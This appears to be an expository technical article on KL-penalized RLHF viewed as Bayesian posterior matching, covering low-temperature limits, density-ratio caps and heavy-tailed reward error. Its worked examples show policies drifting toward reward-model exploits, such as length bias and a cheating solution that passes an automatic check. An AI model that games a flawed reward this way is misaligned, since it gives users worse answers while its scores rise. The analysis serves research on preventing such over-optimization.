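# When posterior-matching objectives turn back into reward maximization: low temperature and heavy-tailed reward error

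## Reward, reference policy and the posterior that a KL penalty defines

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to people's preferences. Developers start with a model trained to predict text. They train a second model on human judgments about which of two answers is better, then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from where it started. The best policy under this penalized objective is a Bayesian posterior, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated score in place of the likelihood.

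Training a policy to match a posterior may still push too hard on a flawed reward, depending on several quantities that the word "posterior" does not specify. A prior holds back conclusions that the evidence alone would support, but having a distribution as the target does not by itself guarantee enough restraint.

### A policy, a score and a penalty

A policy here is a probability distribution over outputs. Suppose a shop's chatbot has three possible replies to a question about opening hours: a curt one (70 percent of the time), an informative one (25 percent) and a long-winded one (5 percent). Those three probabilities are its policy. A language model spreads its probability over vastly more sequences of tokens (word fragments), but the mathematics is the same. The reference policy, π0, is the policy that training starts from and that the KL penalty compares the trained policy with.

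The reward r(x) is a score for each output x. In RLHF it comes from a reward model, which can make errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) attributes these errors to causes including insufficient data and human bias. Human judgments are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68 and 72 percent of the time. A reward model can also learn the wrong feature. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both good and long, so the reward model learns to score length, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Suppose the chatbot's reward model has this fault and gives the three replies 0, 1 and 2 points, from shortest to longest.

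Developers derive reward from human feedback and from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same objective for both, since only the source of the reward r differs.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from π0. It is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the log ratio of the two probabilities:

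KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π0(x) )

A policy that has not moved has a divergence of zero. A chatbot that always gives the long-winded reply has a divergence of log(1/0.05), about 3.0. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where the average E runs over outputs from π, and β, the temperature, sets the price of each unit of divergence. The main purpose of the penalty, as Kwa and colleagues describe it, is to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores, where its errors are hopefully small. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference policy as both a language prior and a trust region.

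At β = 1, the chatbot's reference policy has J = 0.35, which is its average reward. Always giving the top-scoring reply has J = 2 − 3.0 = −1.0, which is worse than not training at all. The best policy lies between these two and can be written as a formula.

### The optimum of the penalized objective

The derivation takes a few lines of algebra. First put both terms of J under one sum, writing r(x) as β · log exp(r(x)/β):

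J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / [π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)] )

This already resembles a KL divergence, except that the expression in square brackets is not a probability distribution: its values need not add up to one. Their sum is the normalizing constant,

Z = Σ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

which is also the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. If Z is finite, dividing by it gives a proper distribution, the reward-tilted target:

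q(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Now substitute Z · q(x) for the bracket. The constant comes out of the sum and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖q)

The first term does not depend on π. The second involves a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions coincide. So J reaches its maximum, β · log Z, at π = q and nowhere else. Maximizing penalized reward and minimizing the divergence from π to q are the same task. (This divergence is not the one in the penalty: the penalty measures distance from the starting point, while KL(π‖q) measures distance from the goal.)

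For the chatbot at β = 1, Z is about 1.75, and the target assigns probabilities of 40, 39 and 21 percent to the curt, informative and long-winded replies. The target's average reward is 0.81 and its divergence from the reference policy is 0.25, so J is 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56. This matches the formula, since the logarithm of 1.75 is also 0.56.

The posterior is well defined only if its normalizing constant Z is finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that Z is always finite when the set of outputs is finite or the reward has an upper bound. Otherwise, finiteness is an assumption that can fail.

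The identity also holds for suboptimal policies, so it can be used for measurement. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses penalized reward to compare training methods because a higher value always means a smaller divergence from the target. A trained model may not reach q, because a network of fixed size may be unable to represent it and common algorithms optimize approximations to J.

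In that paper and in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so a large β there corresponds to a low temperature in the notation above.

Dymetman traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and to Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning of 2010. He says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Physicists know the same expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

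### Reading the target as a posterior

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The reward-tilted target has the same form, with the reference policy π0(x) as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood, and the normalizing constant Z as the overall probability of the evidence.

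The likelihood is usually interpreted as the probability that an action is "optimal". Levine (2018) takes this approach, now called control as inference, in the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. He defines a yes-or-no variable for whether an action is optimal and sets the probability of a yes to exp(r). Conditioning on a yes at every step then gives a distribution over actions in which better-rewarded behavior is exponentially more likely. Levine grants that this may look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" and defends it by its results. Rewards can never be positive under this definition, since a probability cannot exceed one, but subtracting the maximum reward from every score meets this requirement without changing the target distribution.

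In some cases the likelihood can be interpreted as a probability. Korbak and colleagues, for example, suppose that r(x) is the log of the probability that a text x is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r(x)) is that probability, and the target is the distribution of the model's texts given that they are inoffensive. At β = 0.1, the likelihood is the same probability raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each passed the text, although the formula is only counting one judgment ten times. As β falls toward zero, this repeated evidence outweighs the prior, and the target concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference policy can produce.

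Other researchers object more broadly to the Bayesian vocabulary. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, show that this "posterior" generally bears no close relation to the probability, given what an agent knows, that an action is the best one. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 for certain and many others give slightly less than 1. Another action either always gives +2 or always gives −2, with equal probability. An agent that will choose many times should try this uncertain action early, because a single trial settles whether it is the best. The exponentiated-reward rule uses only the action's expected reward, zero, and so almost never picks it over the many actions that give nearly 1. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, attribute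 this failure to the likelihood, which people adopted for mathematical convenience and which ignores uncertainty about the world.

These critics are discussing exploration, not language models, but their point also applies to reward models. A score of 2 enters the formula as 2 whether the reward model was trained on a thousand similar texts or none. The reward-tilted target doesn't discount doubtful scores the way a Bayesian would, unless someone builds that discount into r.

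When an agent acts in a partly random environment, conditioning on optimal results also conditions on good luck. Levine shows that this makes the agent risk-seeking, since one very good possible outcome can outweigh many likely bad ones. He corrects this by holding the environment's behavior fixed and fitting only the policy. The problem does not arise for a single written answer, because choosing a token simply adds it to the text.

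The Bayesian reading still has practical uses. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses it to steer models that can be reached only through a paid interface and so cannot be trained. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel, estimates how much reward each partial run will lead to, and repeatedly drops weak runs and duplicates strong ones. As the number of copies grows, the surviving runs approach samples from the reward-tilted target. On three sets of tasks (online shopping, science experiments and crafting in a text game), the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It trains only a small separate model to estimate the rewards, so it can approach the target without changing the language model. Hwang and colleagues note that a user who wants only one result can keep the run with the highest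 reward, which makes the last step reward maximization rather than sampling from the target.

### The case for calling it inference

Korbak and colleagues make the most direct argument that the Bayesian description is the better one. They begin with training that has no KL penalty. If one output has the highest reward, the policy that maximizes average reward produces that output every time, and if several tie, it produces only those. They call this distribution collapse, and they cite signs of it (repetitive, less fluent text) in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, among other tasks. Better exploration would not prevent collapse, because the collapsed policy is the correct solution to the training objective. A perfect reward would not help either. They write that nobody would want a language model that could produce only the top-scoring text, even if that text were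 truly the best.

With the KL penalty, the optimum keeps some of the reference policy's variety. Korbak and colleagues see this as a different kind of problem, in which designers first choose a target distribution (modeling) and then approximate it or sample from it (inference). This split is useful because it distinguishes a badly chosen target from a poor approximation to a good one. It also allows targets that involve no graded reward, such as the reference policy with every text that contains a curse word removed and the other texts kept in their original proportions.

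They also report what they call a double dissociation: maximizing reward without minimizing divergence leads to degenerate text, while minimizing divergence works well even without reinforcement learning. Their example of the latter is Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a chosen target by minimizing the KL divergence in the opposite direction. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, presents RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

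The argument succeeds against training with no penalty but is weaker as an account of what the penalized objective does. By the identity J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖q), any step that brings the policy closer to the target raises penalized reward by a proportional amount, and vice versa, so neither description is more fundamental. The first half of the dissociation compares a temperature of zero with some moderate temperature, which leaves open what happens in between. Whether collapse is a problem also depends on the task, since variety is useful in storytelling but not when someone asks for the shortest route through a maze. Korbak and colleagues reply to a version of this objection that even for translation or summarization, a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. These are good reasons to keep a distribution,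 but they don't show that any particular β keeps enough of it.

The researchers who proposed the Bayesian view acknowledge its limits. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained against it can find and exploit its mistakes. The Bayesian view does not explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. It also gives little guidance on settings that developers must choose. This last limit matters most here because β is one of those settings. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat training with a KL penalty as one way to condition a model that predicts text, but they are unsure that this is the best way to understand RLHF.

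### Proxy reward, Goodhart's law and heavy tails

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, the true utility is what the designers want, and the reward error is the proxy reward minus the true utility. Suppose the shop's customers value the informative reply at 1 and the other two at 0. The reward model then scores the first two replies correctly and overrates the long-winded one by 2 points. The table shows how this single error affects the reward-tilted target.

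| Policy | Curt | Informative | Long-winded | Proxy reward | True utility | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Target at β = 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Target at β = 0.25 | 0.4% | 8% | 91% | 1.91 | 0.08 | 2.54 |

Customers gain at the moderate temperature, but at the lower one they end up worse off than before training, even though the proxy reward has more than doubled again. This is over-optimization, in which true utility falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

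It is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern later contributed the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. The proxy may be imperfectly correlated with the goal. Optimization may reach extreme cases where the correlation no longer holds. The proxy and the goal may share a cause without either causing the other, as with length and quality. Finally, an adversary may manipulate the proxy.

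In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) distinguish a benign form of the law from a strong one. In the benign form, the proxy stops tracking the goal among the highest scores, but the goal keeps rising. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum. Which form occurs depends heavily on how often the error takes extreme values.

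A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, so that the average of exp(t·X) is infinite for every t above zero. For example, a value above 20 occurs about twice in a billion draws from a standard exponential distribution, but once in 400 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution whose tail falls as 1/x². If reward errors are heavy-tailed and true utility is not, an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from an exceptionally good answer. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while providing no more true utility than it does. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart.

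Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, so a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite at every temperature, and there is no posterior to match. For a real language model, Z is finite because limited output length means there are finitely many outputs. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

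Both trained rows of the table are exact posteriors with the same prior and reward. Being an exact posterior places very little restriction on a policy. For any policy π that can produce exactly the same outputs as π0, setting the reward to β · log(π(x)/π0(x)) makes Z equal 1 and the reward-tilted target equal π, however extreme π is. Any limit on how strongly a given reward shapes the trained model must come from the temperature, the tails of the reward error, or the source of the reward, in particular whether the reward ever depends on the effects of the model's outputs once people use them.

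## Theory: what the target becomes as the temperature falls to zero

If the reward has an upper bound, the reward-tilted target exists at every positive temperature. As the temperature β falls to zero, the target approaches an argmax policy, which puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. How soon this happens depends on how far those outputs outscore the rest and how rare they are under the reference policy.

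### Where a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. An ordinary answer has probability 0.90 under the reference policy and a reward of 1. A good answer has probability 0.0999 and a reward of 2. The third answer, an exploit, has probability 0.0001 and earns a reward of 5 through a flaw in the reward model. The exploit's true utility to the user is 0, while the true utility of each of the other two answers equals its reward.

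| Temperature | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average reward | True utility | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 84% | 15% | 0.07% | 1.16 | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| β = 1 | 76% | 23% | 0.46% | 1.25 | 1.23 | 0.09 |
| β = 0.5 | 46% | 38% | 15% | 2.00 | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 99% | 4.98 | 0.01 | 9.11 |

At β = 2 and β = 1, the target moves probability from the ordinary answer to the good one, and the exploit stays rare. True utility peaks at about 1.30 near β = 0.6, where the exploit has a probability of 5 percent. Halving β to 0.3 raises that probability to 94 percent.

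To locate the change, compare the exploit with the ordinary answer. The odds between them are (0.0001/0.90) · exp(4/β), so the logarithm of the odds is 4/β − 9.1, which crosses zero at β = 0.44. In general, a higher-scoring output a overtakes a more common output b at the temperature

β = (r(a) − r(b)) / log( π0(b) / π0(a) )

Under the same formula, the exploit becomes more probable than the good answer at β = 0.43 and reaches a probability of one half at β = 0.40.

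The crossover temperature is proportional to the reward gap, but it depends on the exploit's rarity only through a logarithm. Doubling the exploit's advantage over the ordinary answer doubles the crossover temperature from 0.44 to 0.88, while making the exploit a hundred times rarer lowers it from 0.44 only to 0.29. Rarity can still matter for a specific long text. If each of its 100 tokens has a probability of one in ten, the log of its prior probability is −230, and an advantage of 4 points overcomes that only at a temperature below about 0.02. But a flaw in a reward model usually raises the score of a whole class of texts, and the crossover temperature then depends on the total probability of the class.

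Whether a given β is low depends on the spread of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten in the formula has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

The average reward never decreases as β falls. Dymetman shows that log Z is a convex function of 1/β whose slope is the target's average reward, and the slope of a convex function cannot decrease. The derivative of the average reward with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under the target. In the example, this variance is 0.24 at β = 1 and about 3.1 at the crossover, where the exploit and the harmless answers have equal weight. A developer who lowers the temperature in steps would therefore see the reward rise slowly and then jump suddenly.

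### The limit for a finite set of outputs

The general case takes little more algebra than the example. Take a finite set of outputs, leaving out any that the reference policy never produces. Let r_max be the highest reward among them, M the set of outputs that earn it, and π0(M) the total probability of M under the reference policy. With r_max subtracted from every reward, so that the likelihood is at most 1 (a shift that applies to Z from here on),

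q(x) = π0(x) · exp( −(r_max − r(x))/β ) / Z

Z = π0(M) + Σ π0(x) · exp( −(r_max − r(x))/β ), where the sum runs over outputs outside M.

As β goes to zero, each of the finitely many exponentials in that sum goes to zero, so Z converges to π0(M). The probability q(x) then converges to π0(x)/π0(M) for outputs in M and to zero for all others. The limit is the reference policy π0 conditioned on a top score.

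In this limit every remaining output is 1/π0(M) times as likely as under π0, so the KL divergence from π0 converges to −log π0(M). For the exploit this is log(10,000), or 9.21, and the divergence is already 9.11 at β = 0.25. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the limit has the smallest KL divergence from π0 of all the argmax policies, which are the policies confined to M.

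The reward that the target gives up is also easy to bound. The restricted reference policy earns r_max and pays a penalty of β · log(1/π0(M)). The target maximizes penalized reward, so it does at least as well, and its average reward is at least as large as its penalized reward. Hence

r_max − E[r(x)] ≤ β · log( 1/π0(M) )

The same argument works for any score c if M is replaced by the set of outputs that score at least c. If the reference policy reaches c once in a million tries, the target's average reward is at least c − 13.8 · β, or about c − 1.4 when β = 0.1. This version is more useful for language models because their best-scoring text may be extremely improbable.

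For a fixed finite problem, the bound is very loose at low temperatures. At β = 0.25 in the example, it allows a shortfall of 2.30, but the actual shortfall is 0.02. The shortfall is this small because the probability outside M is at most exp(−Δ/β)/π0(M), where Δ is the gap between the highest reward and the next highest. Müller and Cayci prove that the shortfall shrinks exponentially in 1/β even for sequences of decisions, and give a lower bound that matches up to a polynomial factor. When many outputs have nearly equal scores, Δ is tiny and the shortfall starts to shrink exponentially only at very low temperatures, while the linear bound doesn't depend on Δ.

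Müller and Cayci obtain these rates from a result that bears more directly on whether posterior matching and reward maximization are different activities. Consider training with no KL penalty at all, by natural gradient ascent, a method that measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change. In continuous time, and for a single choice, each output's probability then grows at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward. Starting from π0, the solution at time t is

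π_t(x) = π0(x) · exp( t · r(x) ) / Z_t

where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. This is exactly the reward-tilted target at temperature 1/t. Müller and Cayci prove the corresponding statement for sequential problems: the optimum of the penalized objective at temperature β is the policy that pure reward ascent from π0 reaches at time 1/β. Adding a KL penalty and stopping reward maximization early lead to the same policies, and lowering the temperature amounts to stopping later.

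The equivalence assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state. A neural network trained on samples satisfies neither condition. The equivalence means that the exact posterior at a positive temperature lies on the path a reward maximizer follows. Whether stopping there is safe depends on how far along the path it is.

### What the limit keeps from the reference policy

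As the temperature falls, the target keeps the reference policy's support, the set of outputs with probability above zero. An output that the reference policy never produces therefore has probability zero in the target at every temperature, however high its reward. Designers can use this property to exclude unsafe actions. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trains controllers for simulated aircraft toward a target of this exponential form, multiplied by an indicator that equals zero for actions that would lead to a crash or other violation. In any state where a safe action exists, the excluded actions have probability zero in the target regardless of their reward. This guarantee covers only the ideal target, because in practice the indicator comes from a learned estimate of safety that can be wrong.

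Language models get little protection of this kind by default. Their final layer gives every token a positive probability, so every text up to the length limit is in the support, including every exploit.

Outputs tied for the highest reward also keep their relative odds. If one was three times as likely as another under π0, it remains so in the limit. Ties are common when the reward comes from an automatic check that an answer either passes or fails. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 19.9 percent of its attempts and passes by cheating in another 0.1 percent. At zero temperature all its outputs pass, and 99.5 percent of them are honest. This distribution is π0 conditioned on passing, and its KL divergence from π0 is log 5, or about 1.6 nats. Low temperature does no special harm here because cheating scores no higher than honest work.

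That protection disappears if cheating scores even slightly higher. Suppose the designers add a small bonus for short solutions and the shortest passing answer is a cheat. M then contains only the cheat, and at a low enough temperature the target concentrates on it, however small the bonus. Low temperature also amplifies noise in the scores. If two equally good answers score 5.00 and 4.99, the difference changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.04 at β = 0.25 and by a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.001. In the limit, the prior odds between outputs with different scores have no effect.

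### A cap on how much likelier any output can become

The best argument for the posterior form is a bound that holds at every temperature. In the shifted notation the likelihood is at most 1, so

q(x) / π0(x) = exp( −(r_max − r(x))/β ) / Z ≤ 1/Z

The left side is the density ratio, which measures how many times more likely an output is under the target than under the reference policy. Since the bound holds for each output, it also holds for any set of outputs, so the target makes any dangerous event at most 1/Z times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

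In the three-answer example, the cap is about 7 at β = 2 and 46 at β = 1. Suppose the reference policy also produced some dangerous text once in a billion answers, too rarely to affect Z. If the text's reward did not exceed 5, the target at β = 1 would produce it at most 46 times in a billion. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the text is or why the reward model scored it highly. An argmax policy chosen without regard to π0 has no such limit and could produce the text every time.

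The cap rises as β falls, reaching about 1,540 at β = 0.5 and 9,930 at β = 0.25, and approaches a limit of 10,000. Each output in M has a likelihood of exactly 1, so Z is at least π0(M) and the cap is at most 1/π0(M). At this limiting value, the cap does not restrict the outputs in M, because it allows their total probability to reach 1. The exploit attains the cap at every temperature, so no tighter bound of this kind is possible without further assumptions.

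A second estimate is better at high temperatures. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, which gives

1/Z ≤ exp( (r_max − E0[r])/β )

where E0[r] is the reference policy's average reward. This estimate does not depend on how rare the best outputs are. If the highest possible reward is 4 points above the reference average, no event becomes more than 55 times likelier at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the estimate is 2 × 10^17, which guarantees nothing of practical value. A designer who wants to rely on this estimate needs a temperature comparable to the distance between the average reward and the highest one.

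The cap also applies only to the exact target, and a policy can violate it while coming close to the best penalized reward. For example, a policy might follow the target 95 percent of the time and otherwise produce one output to which the target assigns a probability of one in a billion. Its KL divergence from the target is about 0.84. Penalized reward falls short of its maximum by β times this divergence, so at β = 0.1 the shortfall is only 0.08. A shortfall that small could easily go unnoticed in training, even though the probability of that output has increased fifty-million-fold. The cap is a safety guarantee only if there is separate assurance that training has matched the target on rare outputs.

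### Sequences of decisions

When an agent makes a series of choices that each affect what it can do next, the problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, possibly at random. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. The penalized version subtracts, at every step, β times the KL divergence between the agent's action distribution and the reference policy's in the same state.

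Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens to this problem as β goes to zero. At a positive temperature the optimal policy has a familiar form in each state s:

π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a)/β )

Here Q(s,a) replaces the immediate reward. It is the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted future rewards and minus the discounted future penalties, assuming optimal behavior afterwards. For bounded rewards, Jhaveri and colleagues prove that each positive temperature has exactly one optimal policy, whatever the starting state, even when states and actions are continuous. Ordinary reward maximization doesn't guarantee a single optimal policy, since many different policies may earn the same maximum total reward.

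The policies also converge to a unique limit as β goes to zero if the numbers of states and actions are finite and at least one reward-maximizing policy has a finite KL divergence from the reference policy. The limit is the reward-maximizing policy with the smallest accumulated divergence, which generalizes the result for a single choice.

However, the limiting policy no longer keeps the reference policy's relative odds among tied actions in every state, because the accumulated divergence includes penalties from later steps. Suppose two actions, A and B, lead to equal total reward. After A, both available actions are optimal at every later step, so the policy can follow a uniform reference policy without penalty. After B, only one of two actions is optimal at each later step, and choosing it adds a penalty of log 2 every time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, these penalties sum to 9 ·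 log 2 when discounted to the original choice. The limiting policy therefore prefers A to B by 512 to 1, although the reference policy gives them equal probability. Jhaveri and colleagues observed such an effect in a three-state problem with the same discount factor, where the learned policy collapsed onto one of two optimal actions.

For a model that writes text and receives one undiscounted reward at the end, this effect is ordinary conditioning. Complete texts that tie for the top score keep their relative odds. A first word becomes more likely if a larger share of its continuations under the reference policy reach the top score.

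The temperature decoupling gambit, a method named by Jhaveri and colleagues, keeps the reference odds in every state. It computes Q at one temperature, chooses actions at a higher one, and lowers both so that the ratio of the first to the second goes to zero. The effect of future penalties on the choice then vanishes. If the reference policy gives the best actions at least some fixed probability in every state, the resulting policies converge to the reference policy restricted to optimal actions in each state. However, at any given temperature the policy does not optimize the penalized objective.

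Jhaveri and colleagues prove that, as the temperature falls to zero, values converge to the best that the reference policy can reach with positive probability, which in continuous problems may be less than the true maximum. In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, the reference policy picks uniformly, and the reward is 1 for exactly one half and 0 for everything else. The reference policy picks one half with probability zero, and so does every policy at a finite KL divergence from it. The penalized optimum is therefore the uniform policy at every temperature, with an average reward of 0, even though the best possible reward is 1.

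This protects against a spike of zero width but little else. If the reward is 1 across a millionth of the interval, the target puts half its probability there at β = 0.07. As in the discrete case, the 1/β needed to reach half grows only logarithmically as the high-reward region shrinks.

Even when the values converge, the policies may not. If the reference policy always gives the best actions a probability of at least p, Jhaveri and colleagues show that the error in Q is at most a constant times β · log(1/p). The proof uses the inequality behind the density-ratio cap, that Z is at least the prior probability of the best outputs. But the policy depends on Q divided by β, so an error proportional to β may change the probabilities by a fixed amount however small β becomes. Jhaveri and colleagues know of no general result that rules this out for continuous problems. An engineer who lowers the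 temperature in such problems can predict the reward that the optimal policy will approach, but not which behavior will produce it.

### The cost of learning the target from data

The posterior form has a statistical advantage as well, and this too depends on the temperature. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, asks how many observations an algorithm needs to find a policy whose penalized value is within ε of the best. The setting is a finite decision process with known rewards between 0 and 1 and unknown transition probabilities. The algorithm has a simulator that it can query for the next state after any action in any state. With K state–action pairs and an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the required number of observations is, up to logarithmic factors,

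K · H³ / ( ε · max(ε, β) )

An algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated problem achieves this rate. Liu proves that, over a wide range of accuracies, no algorithm can do better, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers.

Without a penalty, the corresponding number of observations is K · H³/ε². For an accuracy of ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the unpenalized problem needs about 10,000 · K · H³ observations. The penalized problem needs about 1,000 · K · H³ at β = 0.1, but it loses this advantage once β is no larger than ε, so at β = 0.001 it also needs about 10,000 · K · H³.

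The rate depends on how the error δ in the estimated values compares with β. If δ is much smaller than β, it shifts the action probabilities only slightly, and the loss is of order δ²/β. If δ is much larger than β, the policy is nearly deterministic and may put most of its probability on the wrong action, for a loss of about δ. Because δ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations, δ² shrinks as one over the number of observations, which gives the faster rate. In simulations of a small problem with a horizon of 40 steps, Liu found both rates, and the change between them occurred near the predicted sample size.

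As in the single-choice case, a policy's shortfall in penalized value equals β times its KL divergence from the target posterior, now measured between distributions over whole trajectories. A policy is therefore within ε of the best value exactly when this divergence is at most ε/β. When β is smaller than ε, the divergence can exceed 1, so a policy can be within ε of the best value and still differ substantially from the posterior it is supposed to match.

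This target keeps the environment's true randomness fixed, which is the correction for good luck that Levine's tutorial describes. Learning the uncorrected posterior is much harder at low temperatures because the number of observations needed grows exponentially in H/β. In one simulated example, Liu's estimates of the uncorrected posterior stayed far from the truth until the number of samples per state–action pair was of order exp(H/(2β)), which is about 22,000 when H/β = 20. For the corrected target, eight samples per pair were enough to bring the error below 0.1.

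Liu's theorem concerns learning how an environment responds, so it applies more naturally to an agent than to a model writing a single answer, where the effect of each token is known in advance. It does not cover neural networks or the need to explore without a simulator. Liu cites earlier work that found the same two regimes for single decisions.

Some algorithms add a KL penalty only to make an unpenalized problem easier to solve. Liu calculates that, for horizon H and a uniform reference policy over A actions, β must be about ε/(H · log A) to bring the penalized optimum within ε of the true one. For any sizable H or A, this is well below ε, and the algorithm needs as many observations as plain reward maximization does.

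## Theory: why a KL penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed

The zero-temperature limit and the density-ratio cap both assume that rewards have an upper bound. Without one, the reward-tilted target exists only if high rewards become rare fast enough to keep the normalizing constant Z, the average of exp(r/β), finite.

### Which tails allow a target

Take a reward that is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. This is a power law, a standard example of a heavy tail, and its average is 1.5. Its density is 3/x⁴, so

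Z = ∫ (3/x⁴) · exp(x/β) dx, from x = 1 to infinity

An exponential eventually outgrows any power of x, so the integral diverges at every temperature. Raising β only makes the growth start at a larger x. At β = 100, the integrand shrinks until x = 400, then grows, and passes 1 near x = 3,100. The same divergence occurs for every heavy-tailed reward, by the definition of a heavy tail.

When Z is infinite, there is also no best policy. Capping the reward at B makes the normalizing constant a finite Z_B, and the target policy for the capped reward has a penalized reward of β · log Z_B. The same policy does at least as well under the original reward, which is never lower than the capped one. Z_B grows without limit as B rises, so the penalized objective J has no maximum. The formula β · log Z for the maximum is called the Gibbs variational principle, and Rodríguez Gálvez proves it only for finite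 Z in *The Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker-Varadhan lemma*.

Now suppose that the reward exceeds x with probability exp(−λx), an exponential tail with average 1/λ. Then

Z = λ · ∫ exp( −(λ − 1/β)·x ) dx, from x = 0 to infinity

The integral is finite only if β > 1/λ, so the target exists only above this critical temperature. Above it, Z = λβ/(λβ − 1), and the target is another exponential distribution, with average reward β/(λβ − 1). For λ = 1, the average reward is 2 at β = 2, 11 at β = 1.1 and 101 at β = 1.01, and there is no optimum when β ≤ 1.

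Finally, suppose that the reward has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its density falls as exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²), and the squared term eventually outweighs x/β however small β is. Completing the square in the exponent gives

Z = exp( μ/β + σ²/(2β²) )

This is finite at every temperature. The target is a normal distribution with mean μ + σ²/β and the same variance. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is σ²/(2β²), so the gain in average reward, σ²/β, equals σ · √(2·KL). A normally distributed reward would therefore produce the square-root relation between reward and divergence that Anthropic found in its experiments, which the Bayesian reading did not explain.

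*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards whose probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants. The normal distribution has θ = 2, the exponential has θ = 1, and θ below 1 gives heavy tails. If the tail falls at exactly this rate, Z is finite when x^θ grows faster than x/β, which happens at every temperature for θ above 1 and at none for θ below 1. Power laws have heavier tails than this bound allows for any positive θ.

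### High reward for almost no divergence

Penalized reward has no maximum when Z is infinite, but we can't tell from this alone what the high-scoring policies look like. Kwa and colleagues construct some of them. By their Theorem 1, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any M, and any ε > 0, there is a second distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the first is below ε.

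For a threshold t and a constant c, the construction raises the total probability of values above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scales down the probability of all other values to compensate. Values above t then contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average, whatever t is. For the power law with tail 1/x³ and c = 10, they contribute 15, because values above t average 1.5·t.

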